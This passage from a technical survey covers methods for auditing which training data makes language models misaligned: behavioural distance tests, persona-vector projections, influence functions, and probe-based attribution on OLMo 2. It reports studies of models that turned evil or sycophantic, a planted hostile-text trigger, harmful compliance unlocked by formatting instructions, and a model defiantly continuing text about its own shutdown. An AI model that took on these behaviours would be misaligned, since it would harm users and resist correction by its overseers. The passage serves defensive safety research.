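where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the kernel is the product of the two labels, the squared MMD is the square of the rate difference.

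| Change in rate | $W_1$ | Squared MMD | KL of new from old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.027 |
| 46% to 50% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 0% to 4% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | infinite |

For a binary label, the Wasserstein distance gives only the size of the rate difference, not its direction. KL, like an odds ratio, gives more weight to changes in rare behaviors. It becomes infinite when the old rate is zero, because the ratio inside the logarithm divides by that rate.

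An infinite divergence could easily arise in an audit. If $S$ is the only cause of a behavior, removing it lowers the rate to zero, and the divergence of the full-data model from the reduced one is infinite whether the original rate was 4% or 90%. Sampling can also make the estimated divergence infinite when the true one is finite, because a model with a true rate of 2% gives no harmful answer in 100 about 13% of the time. Adding a small count to each category before dividing keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the size of that count.

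A distance between labels can still be useful if the auditor computes it prompt by prompt. Suppose removing $S$ raises the rate by 20 percentage points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest. The changes cancel, so $A(S)$ is zero, but the squared MMD averaged over prompts is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

### Graded scores

With graded scores, the Wasserstein distance can show something that a single rate can't. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, prove that in one dimension

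$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int|F_\mu(t)-F_\nu(t)|\,dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of answers that score $t$ or less. If the scores measure alignment, $F(t)$ is the misalignment rate with a threshold of $t$. The distance therefore adds up the absolute rate differences at every possible threshold, and the auditor doesn't have to choose one.

In the earlier invented example, removing $S$ lowered the rate on advice prompts by 20 points with a threshold of 30, but by only 2 points with a threshold of 50. Suppose every answer in the lowest band scored 15, every answer in the middle band scored 40, and every answer in the highest band scored 75. The rate difference is then 20 points for thresholds between 15 and 40, and 2 points for thresholds between 40 and 75, so $W_1=0.20\times25+0.02\times35=5.7$ points on the 100-point scale.

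The mean score also rises by 5.7 points, from 41.5 to 47.2. The distance and the change in the mean are equal in size whenever the rate moves in the same direction at every threshold, and then the change in the mean is more useful because its sign shows the direction. The two differ when some answers get better and others get worse, much as the mean and the distance did for the training runs that split between rates of 0% and 40%. It therefore makes sense to compute both.

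KL suits graded scores less well because it treats them as unrelated categories. Moving a tenth of the answers from 31 to 29 can count as much as moving them from 90 to 10. KL is also infinite if the new model gives even one answer a score that the old model's sample doesn't contain. Weed and Bach (2017) point out in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the Wasserstein distance generally stays finite in such cases. In one dimension, its sampling error with $n$ answers shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, as the error of a rate does.

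### Embedded texts

The Wasserstein distance becomes very hard to estimate in an embedding with many dimensions. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a short argument for why. Suppose a model's possible answers fill a $d$-dimensional region and the auditor has sampled $n$ of them. Balls of radius $r$ around the sampled points cover a volume of roughly $n\,r^d$. If $r$ is much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$, most of the region lies outside the balls, so most of the probability mass has to travel further than $r$ to reach a sampled point. Even the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from is therefore at least about $n^{-1/d}$. Chewi and colleagues prove that in three or more dimensions this distance is also at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$.

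Leaving out the constants, the errors look like this:

| Dimensions | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers reduces the error tenfold in one dimension, but by less than 5% in a hundred dimensions. Text embeddings often have hundreds of coordinates or more, but how fast the error falls depends on the dimension of the region the answers occupy, which may be much smaller.

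Because of this error, two samples from the same model look far apart. An auditor can estimate how much distance chance alone produces by repeatedly shuffling the two sets of answers together, splitting them at random and recomputing the distance. But a real change in behavior may be small by comparison. Chewi and colleagues add that the transport distance comes mostly from global features of the distributions in one dimension, but mostly from local irregularities in three or more. For embedded answers, those irregularities are the gaps between individual texts, which don't matter to someone asking about a propensity.

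#### Projection and smoothing

One remedy is to project the embeddings onto a line, where distances are easy to estimate. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the one-dimensional distances over many directions, and *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies error rates for it that do not depend on the dimension. But averaging dilutes any difference that lies along a single direction. If all the answers shift by a distance of 1 in a 768-dimensional embedding, the shift along a random direction averages only about 0.03. A judge's score avoids most of this dilution because it reduces each text to a single number chosen to capture the behavior.

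Another remedy is to add random noise to both samples, so that the exact position of each text matters less. The error can then shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, but the auditor can no longer detect differences at scales finer than the noise, and the constant multiplying this rate may grow quickly with dimension. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-{\alpha}, p}$* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of distances that give less weight to fine detail, with an error bound whose exponent doesn't depend on the dimension but whose constant does.

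### Why a small error can mean little

The error of an estimated MMD also shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension if the kernel is bounded, because the estimate is an average of similarities over pairs of answers. This doesn't guarantee that a test has high power, the probability of detecting a real difference, because the true MMD may be smaller than the error.

With a kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, MMD can be tiny even when two models never give the same answer. If each model chooses uniformly from its own set of a million answers, and the sets don't overlap, the true squared MMD is only two in a million. With 100 answers from each model, there is a 99% chance that no text appears twice, in which case every pair of answers has similarity zero and the estimated MMD is zero.

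Two distributions with a small MMD can also still be far apart in Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) considers bounds of the form $W_1\le C\cdot\mathrm{MMD}^{\delta}$. Because the two distances have such different error rates, $\delta$ can be at most $2/d$ without restrictions on the distributions. In ten dimensions, an MMD of 0.01 would therefore allow a Wasserstein distance on the order of $0.01^{0.2}\approx0.4$.

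#### KL from the models' own probabilities

KL is easier to estimate for texts than for scores if the auditor has both models, because a language model gives the probability of any text. The auditor samples answers from the new model and averages $\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$. This estimate is unbiased and needs no embedding or kernel. It stays finite if neither model's sampling settings rule out any tokens.

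A small KL divergence between two models' text distributions rules out a large change in any behavior. A judge's label depends only on the prompt and the text, so the KL between label distributions can't exceed the KL between text distributions, and by Pinsker's inequality the behavior's rate can't change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But this bound reaches 100 percentage points at 2 nats, which is the KL for a 200-token answer if the models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token. For most pairs of fine-tuned models, the bound probably doesn't rule out any change.

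### A test on behavior scores

An estimated distance doesn't tell an auditor whether the model has really changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn the comparison of scores into a statistical test with a tolerance $\epsilon$, so that small changes don't count. The test works like a series of bets. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier batches to give higher values to the original model's scores than to the changed model's. The bettor starts with a fortune $M_0=1$, and each new prompt multiplies it:

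$$M_t=M_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores, between 0 and 1, of the two models' answers to the same prompt. The underlying distance is the largest difference between the two models' average values of $\phi$, over all networks $\phi$ of the chosen type. The $W_1$ distance is defined the same way, except that $\phi$ can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1.

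If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, each bet multiplies the fortune by at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}\le1$ on average, so the probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the fortune reaches 20. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.1 higher for the original model's answer on every prompt, and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. The fortune then grows by about 7.8% per prompt and reaches 20 after 40 prompts. Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, which slows the growth.

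Ordinary tests aren't designed to be repeated as data arrives, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples, after every batch, and its false-positive rate rose to 8.3% for two of three models. That is only two false alarms in 24 repetitions for each of those two models, so the experiment is weak evidence, but the problem is well established in theory.

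#### How many answers it took

The main experiment measured the toxicity of text from three open models fine-tuned on unsafe answers. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer samples for versions further from the original. In a comparison of translation quality between two models, about 100 samples were enough in nearly every run.

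To set the tolerance, they measured how far the scores moved when they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, which gave $\epsilon=0.0038$. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as classification, translation and writing code. Average toxicity rose in all five resulting models, and the test flagged each of them at this tolerance. The model trained on a mixture that included stereotype detection became more toxic than another version of Llama 3 that had been tuned to refuse less.

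In these comparisons, the mean toxicity, the Wasserstein distance and the neural network's distance all rose together, so comparing means would have led to much the same conclusion. The distances are more useful when the tails differ. Richter and colleagues give the example of a normal and a Poisson distribution that both have mean 1 and variance 1. About a sixth of the normal distribution lies below zero, compared with none of the Poisson distribution. If scores below zero were unsafe, comparing means and variances would not reveal this difference.

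The test can miss a backdoor that the prompts don't trigger. Its guarantee also covers only the sampling of answers from two fixed models, so a positive result could come from the training seed rather than from removing $S$. To account for this, an auditor could set $\epsilon$ to the typical distance between models trained with different seeds. The auditor should estimate that distance from as many answers as the test will use, because in one case study the estimated distances kept rising with more data without levelling off.

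### Tests on whole texts

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the MMD to test whether a company that offers access to an open model is running that model. Its best kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Unlike the kernel that looks for identical texts, it can find similarities even in a small sample. However, it can't distinguish all distributions, because it only compares how often each token appears at each position.

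They asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that ran at reduced numerical precision (quantized models) or put a hidden watermark in their outputs. It had much less power to detect 16-bit precision, the mildest reduction. They then tested 31 commercial services running Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

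Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, later got much worse results with the same kernel. Against quantized versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Both studies used 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, so the reason for the discrepancy isn't obvious. The test did better for larger models, but it fell to about chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. That drop is less surprising, because replacing a fifth of the answers makes the squared MMD 25 times smaller than replacing all of them. The effect of a harmful answer that appears only occasionally would be diluted in the same way.

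Cai and colleagues also report that running the same model on different software can lead to false results. An auditor comparing retrained models should therefore generate all the answers with the same software and settings.

#### Why style dominates

A test on texts responds to any difference in wording, and most such differences have nothing to do with harm. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code. Even after one pass over the code, the test detected the change in continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. An auditor who removes a large $S$ will probably get a positive result whether or not $S$ affected the behavior.

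A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the propensity being studied has changed. If a model starts adding one word to the beginning of every answer, all the later tokens move over by one position. Under a kernel that compares tokens position by position, there are then almost no matches between the old answers and the new ones, even if the advice in them is exactly as harmful as before. An embedding would be less sensitive to the extra word, but it would still be affected by changes in tone, length or topic.

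Where Gao and colleagues could check programming answers automatically, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD. In some cases the MMD was large although both models got nearly everything wrong, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. MMD's sensitivity to the kind of error might help an auditor who cares about the kind of harm as well as its rate. To measure the rate itself, the auditor can replace the string kernel with one that compares the judge's labels, but then the squared MMD is again just the squared rate difference.

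### Transport between datasets

Transport distances can also compare datasets instead of a model's answers. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) values training examples without training a model, using the Wasserstein distance between the training set and a clean validation set. In this calculation, the distance between two labeled examples is the distance between their features plus a multiple of the distance between their classes. The distance between two classes is the Wasserstein distance between all the examples with one label and all those with the other.

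Finding the best transport plan also gives each training example $i$ a price $f_i$, from the dual version of the optimization problem. The example's score is its price minus the average price of the others:

$$f_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}f_j$$

LAVA scores each training example by how fast the distance between the training and validation sets grows as more weight moves onto that example. Removing an example with a high positive score should bring the two sets closer together. Just and colleagues report that LAVA finds mislabeled and poisoned data better than earlier methods, and in far less time. According to Kessler, Le and Nguyen, one practical limit is that LAVA requires the entire dataset as input.

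Under assumptions about how smoothly the model, the loss and the labels vary, the validation loss is at most the training loss, plus a constant times the distance, plus an error term. A small distance therefore limits how far the validation loss can exceed the training loss, but a large distance doesn't imply that the validation loss is higher. The bound is also likely to be very loose for emergent misalignment, where the test prompts are deliberately far from the training data.

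The distance between datasets doesn't measure their causal effect on behavior. Suppose an auditor uses good career advice as the validation set. Harmless cooking recipes would be far from it, and subtly wrong career advice would be close. An auditor following LAVA's scores would remove the recipes, although the subtly wrong advice is what makes the model misaligned. Computing the scores involves no training, so they have no training noise, but they also can't show what a model learns from an example. The auditor would still have to retrain the model without the selected data and measure the rate of misaligned behavior.

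#### Explaining a distance

*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) addresses the narrower question of which data points and features account for an already computed Wasserstein distance. The method keeps the optimal transport plan fixed and divides the distance among the pairs of points the plan matches, so that the contributions add up to the whole distance. If the plan matches two equally weighted pairs at distances of 1 and 3, the second pair accounts for 75% of the Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ and 90% with $p=2$, because squaring gives longer distances more weight.

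An auditor could apply this method to the answers of two models and find, for example, that most of the distance comes from prompts about cooking, or from a change in length. That would help separate changes in style from changes in substance. But the points in this calculation are answers, so the method doesn't trace the shift to any training data. Naumann and colleagues say they aim to characterize the shift itself, unlike earlier work that explains how a shift affects a model.

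#### Ranges for influence scores

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the training data might change. For each training example, the method gives the range of influence scores over all training distributions within distance $\epsilon$ of the actual one, rather than a single score. For convex models, such as logistic regression, the range is approximately the original score plus or minus $\epsilon L$, where $L$ describes how sharply the score responds to changes in the data. If the ranges of two examples don't overlap, their ranking is certified for all of those distributions.

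For an image classifier, ordinary distances between features gave ranges so wide that the method certified none of the rankings. The data vary very little along some directions in feature space, and the scores are extremely sensitive to changes along those directions. Li, Li and Chen therefore measured distances relative to the variation in each direction, and certified 68.7% of the rankings. The two results aren't directly comparable, because changing the measure of distance also changes which datasets count as nearby. Li, Li and Chen trained only the network's final linear layer, which has 5,130 parameters, so the result may not carry over to models whose layers are all trained.

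An auditor could in principle compute such ranges with the rate of harmful advice as the query, to see whether an example's rank might change if the dataset were slightly different. But a stable influence score can still poorly predict the effect of retraining, so the ranges wouldn't show whether the score is right.

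## Can a direction in the model's activations stand for the behavior?

An auditor who builds a query from sampled and judged answers learns nothing about a behavior that never appears in the sample. The auditor can instead measure something inside the model that changes with the behavior. At every layer, a language model turns the text so far into lists of several thousand numbers, called activations. The activations for answers with a trait such as flattery or malice often differ in a consistent direction from those for answers without it. Once the auditor knows this direction, scoring a training example can take as little as one pass through the model, with no gradients and no judge.

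### From contrasting answers to a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the best-known version of this method in 2025, call such directions persona vectors. They give the model some system prompts that encourage a trait and others that suppress it, and compare its activations under the two conditions. Let $a(x,y)$ be the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, usually scaled to length 1:

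$$v=\frac{\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}}{\lVert\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}\rVert}$$

The projection $v^\top a(x,y)$ then gives how far an answer lies along the direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses it to measure traits in answers to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also uses the same vectors for steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes. If steering strengthens the trait, the direction has some causal effect on the behavior.

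This helps with rare behaviors because a model that gives harmful advice once in 1,000 answers may give it almost every time when a system prompt demands it. But the model's activations may differ between harmful advice it was told to give and harmful advice it gives unprompted. The method also needs a model that can show the trait when told to, because if the model refuses, the difference of averages will mostly reflect refusals. Most research has covered only a handful of traits, though *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compiles an inventory of 53.

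The directions often exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, and these vectors still steered the finished model. An auditor can therefore take a direction from the model before fine-tuning and use it as a fixed reference. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does this with seven traits, measuring how far each checkpoint has moved along each direction. The same approach can track sycophancy through a whole training pipeline.

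### Scoring training examples

The simplest score for a training example is the projection of its answer, $v^\top a(x,y)$, which is called the vector filter. Chen and colleagues use the projection difference, which subtracts the projection of the answer $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt before fine-tuning:

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Suppose an auditor projects three invented training examples onto a malice direction:

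| Training example | Training answer (vector filter) | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech for a play | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Subtly bad career advice | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Sound career advice | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The vector filter ranks the villain's speech first, but the model already writes such speeches when asked, so training on another should change little. The projection difference ranks the bad career advice first because it is the only example that differs from what the model would have written.

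Chen and colleagues showed that projections can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular persona. Both scores use only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it. However, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that such scores do not model how an individual example changes the parameters.

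### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine the direction with an influence function. Their query is the activation of the direction on a test text $x$, $f_v(x)=v^\top a(x)$, and its gradient takes the place of the output's gradient in the usual formula:

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

This works perfectly if the rate $p$ depends on the weights only through the direction's activation $s$ and increases with it. Then $p=g(s)$ for some increasing function $g$, and the chain rule gives $\nabla p=g'(s)\,\nabla s$. Every example's influence on the rate is the same multiple of its influence on the activation, so the rankings are identical. In reality the rate depends on other things too. The calculation also keeps the test text fixed, so the score measures how training would change the model's representation of a given answer, whereas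 a propensity changes when the model starts writing different answers. Steering gives some reason to expect these two changes to occur together.

#### Approximations that lead to the projection scores

Kowal and colleagues show that a series of approximations turns Concept Influence into the projection difference and then into the vector filter. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on text $x$ with respect to the weights, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss on $z$ with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, $\nabla f_v(x)=J_x^\top v$ and, for the weights that affect this layer, $\nabla L(z)=J_z^\top g_z$. The approximations are:

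1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives $-v^\top J_xJ_z^\top g_z$. This is gradient similarity with the direction as the query.
2. Replace $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity as well, which leaves $-v^\top g_z$.
3. Replace $-g_z$ with $a(x_z,y)-a(x_z,y')$, on the grounds that lowering the loss moves the activations from those of the model's own answer toward those of the training answer. The result is the projection difference.
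4. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves the vector filter.

The second step, setting $J_xJ_z^\top$ to the identity, is the most drastic. This matrix describes how a weight update that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts them on the test text. The step therefore assumes that the shift carries over in full, even when the test question is about a completely different subject. It also removes the test text from the formula, so the score is the same whichever prompts the auditor cares about.

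The third step would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between the two sets of activations. For a real language-model loss, the step is closer to an analogy, and the derivation does not bound the error.

The approximations save a lot of time. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples, without counting the calculation of the inverse Hessian:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
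|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt.

#### Tests on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school math problems with wrong solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained the model. A judge then scored the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

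For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on all of them. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on its most influential subset gave about 10.

The projection scores beat the ordinary influence function when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. They did much worse on the math mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples. We would expect this failure from the second approximation, since a shift in the activations on a math problem may not carry over to a question about revenge. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that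 subtracting the model's own answer helps when the model is already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama, the influence function did worse than the methods that use a direction, although insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned.

The influence function in these comparisons had a weak query. It used the loss on the few answers with the highest trait scores, rather than the gradient of the behavior's rate, which is a centered average over flagged and harmless answers. The results therefore show that a direction is a better query than a handful of outputs, but not that it is better than the rate. The choice of query clearly matters, because Concept Influence and the influence function treat the training examples in the same way, yet their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

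Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. The vector filter, the crudest of the methods, did best on this data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradients when the training and test domains differ a lot, and projections when they are close.

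### Preference data in OLMo 2

The most realistic test so far is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire studied a behavior that emerged by accident, rather than from planted bad data, in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model's developers first trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preference pairs, with DPO. After the first stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

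The preference data may have taught the model to comply with harmful requests because of how the developers built the data. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The developers used the highest-scoring answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If a harmful answer scored highest and the rejected answer was a refusal, the pair trained the model to comply.

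#### Difference vectors

Xiao and Aranguri represent both the behavior and each preference pair as a difference between two answers to the same prompt. All activations come from layer 20 of the model before DPO. For a prompt on which the two checkpoints behave differently, the behavior vector is the average activation on the later checkpoint's answer minus that on the earlier checkpoint's answer. Averaging over $K$ such prompts gives the direction

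$$v=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[a(x_k,y_k^{\text{after}})-a(x_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\big].$$

The vector for preference pair $i$ is $d_i=a(x_i,y_i^{\text{accepted}})-a(x_i,y_i^{\text{rejected}})$, and its score is the cosine of the angle between $d_i$ and $v$. A high score means the shift from the rejected answer to the accepted one resembles the change the model went through.

To find suitable prompts, they had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the later checkpoint misbehaved, and only with the formatting instruction. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, while the lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse.

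#### Retraining results

They then changed the preference data, which contained 378,000 pairs, and repeated the DPO stage. They measured the harmful response rate on 120 prompts of the same type from real users, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

| Change to the data | Fall in the harmful rate | Effect on math performance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top pairs | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
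| Remove all pairs involving four of the source models | 84% | No significant change |

These reductions are relative, so a 63% reduction from a hypothetical rate of 20% would be an attribution of 12.6 percentage points. Removing or swapping pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Swapping works better than removal, presumably because a swapped pair trains the model toward the opposite behavior, while a removed pair has no effect. The 84% isn't directly comparable, because dropping four source models probably removes far more data. If all 20 models had supplied answers equally often, more than a third of the pairs would contain an answer from one of the four.

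The average direction, a variant of the method and two versions of an AI judge each produced a different set of four models to drop. The best set came from the variant, which compares each pair with all 150 behavior vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. An average can evidently obscure distinct ways of showing the same behavior.

#### Comparison with a judge and gradients

Xiao and Aranguri compared the direction with two baselines. One ranked the pairs by how much more toxic GPT-5 mini found the accepted answer than the rejected one, and the other used LESS, a gradient method they adapted to DPO. Ranking by the direction reduced the behavior most when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both baselines reduced it more for the smallest removals. The direction may be better at finding a large set of relevant pairs than at picking out the few worst.

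Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts, which the gradient method also used but the judge baseline didn't need. The search required judging 100 answers from each of two checkpoints to each of 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, for a total of 3.2 million answers. At the judge baseline's implied price per answer, the judging alone would cost about $2,000. An auditor could probably manage with a much smaller search, and would have to for the total cost to be lower than the judge's.

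### Looking for unknown behaviors

The same vectors can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri computed behavior vectors for random user prompts and difference vectors for random preference pairs, and grouped both by their cosine similarities. One group of pairs was associated with longer greetings and another with changes in formatting. Two groups involved harmful requests that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterward. The accepted answers in one of these groups complied, which explains the change, but those in the other refused, so the model had learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to train.

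This shows that compliance with harmful requests increased, but the clusters mixed requests with and without formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the specific behavior they studied.

Kowal and colleagues tried another way to find a direction without naming the behavior. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared, then looked for internal features that existed only after this training. When they ranked the training data by these features, they found the responsible examples with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946. But these examples all contained the same conspicuous trigger, which makes them much easier to find than subtly bad advice.

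### Many features, and simulated subsets

A single direction can't show which parts of a behavior a training example affects. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They fit a linear regression that uses these features to predict the log-probability that Llama 3.2 3B begins its answer with "I can't". For each training example, they take one training step and estimate how the regression's coefficients change. The coefficients can change either because the prompts now activate different features or because the model is now more likely to refuse.

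The results include side effects that can't be seen from a single score. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended, but it also affected a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups. The overall influence score is harder to use for attributing a propensity. It is positive when an example pushes the coefficients further in the direction they already point, and many of the largest coefficients predict compliance, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the example makes the model refuse more.

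The regression also captures only part of the behavior. It classified 64% to 70% of the model's decisions correctly, but on one test set, always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 68% of the time. After human reviewers removed the examples that the method had flagged as having the wrong effects, a retrained model judged 84.0% of 200 test prompts correctly, compared with 79.5% for a model trained on all the examples, a difference of nine prompts. Habibi and colleagues used one seed and did not test the effect of removing the same number of random examples.

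*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to imitate training on subsets of the data. For each of $K$ overlapping subsets, the method learns a small adjustment, computed from the activations, that changes the frozen model's output as training on that subset should. Applying adjustment $k$ lowers the loss on a test text by $y_k$. If the effects of single examples are additive, then $y\approx Mw$, where $M$ records which examples belong to which subsets and $w$ holds each example's influence. There are far more examples than subsets, so the method looks for a solution in which most influences are zero.

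On models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE predicted the effect of pretraining subsets better than the methods Dagli and colleagues compared it with. It took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for a gradient method, but its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was only 0.16 to 0.18. Its queries were losses on single texts, and it can make the mistakes common with such queries. For example, when a model defiantly continued a sentence about humans shutting it down, STRIDE's top result was advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown.

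However, the recovery step does not require $y_k$ to be a loss. An auditor could have each adjusted model answer the test prompts, then use the change in the judged rate of the behavior as $y_k$. With 100 subsets and 440 answers for each, a judge would have to read 44,000 answers. Each rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and many subsets may change the rate by less than that.

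### Topic or propensity?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a direction may represent a text's topic rather than a disposition to behave in a certain way. If malicious answers tend to mention weapons and harmless ones don't, the difference between their average activations is partly a weapons direction. A training example that warns people about weapons would then get a high score.

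Luo and colleagues compared a direction that represents whether a question is unanswerable with influence scores for the model's tendency to decline such questions. Training examples at both ends of the influence ranking had much higher projections onto this direction than average. Projections onto the direction could therefore be used to find relevant examples, but not to distinguish those expected to make the model decline more often from those expected to make it decline less.

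They also retrained models after rewriting the answers in selected examples. When they rewrote the answers to decline the question, changing the examples with the highest projections had much less effect than changing those chosen by influence. Many of the high-projection examples probably declined already, so rewriting them changed little. When they rewrote the answers to answer the question instead, the two selections had about the same effect.

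That direction came from a property of questions. Directions built from contrasting answers are less likely to track topic, especially when both answers belong to the same prompt, because the shared topic largely cancels. In the OLMo 2 study, the highest- and lowest-ranked pairs were both mostly about sexual stories and insults, but they differed in whether the accepted answer complied. The datasets that Kowal and colleagues used reduce the problem in a similar way, since their harmless and harmful halves answer the same kinds of question.

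Steering is a more direct test. When Xiao and Aranguri added their direction to the pre-DPO model's activations, the model complied with many more harmful requests that included formatting instructions, but hardly any more of those that didn't. A direction that represented only harmful topics, or compliance in general, should have affected both. This is strong evidence that the direction controls the behavior, but only retraining can test whether examples with high scores push the model along that direction during training.

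Retraining tests can also mix up topic and behavior. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the data with different methods:

| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
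| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

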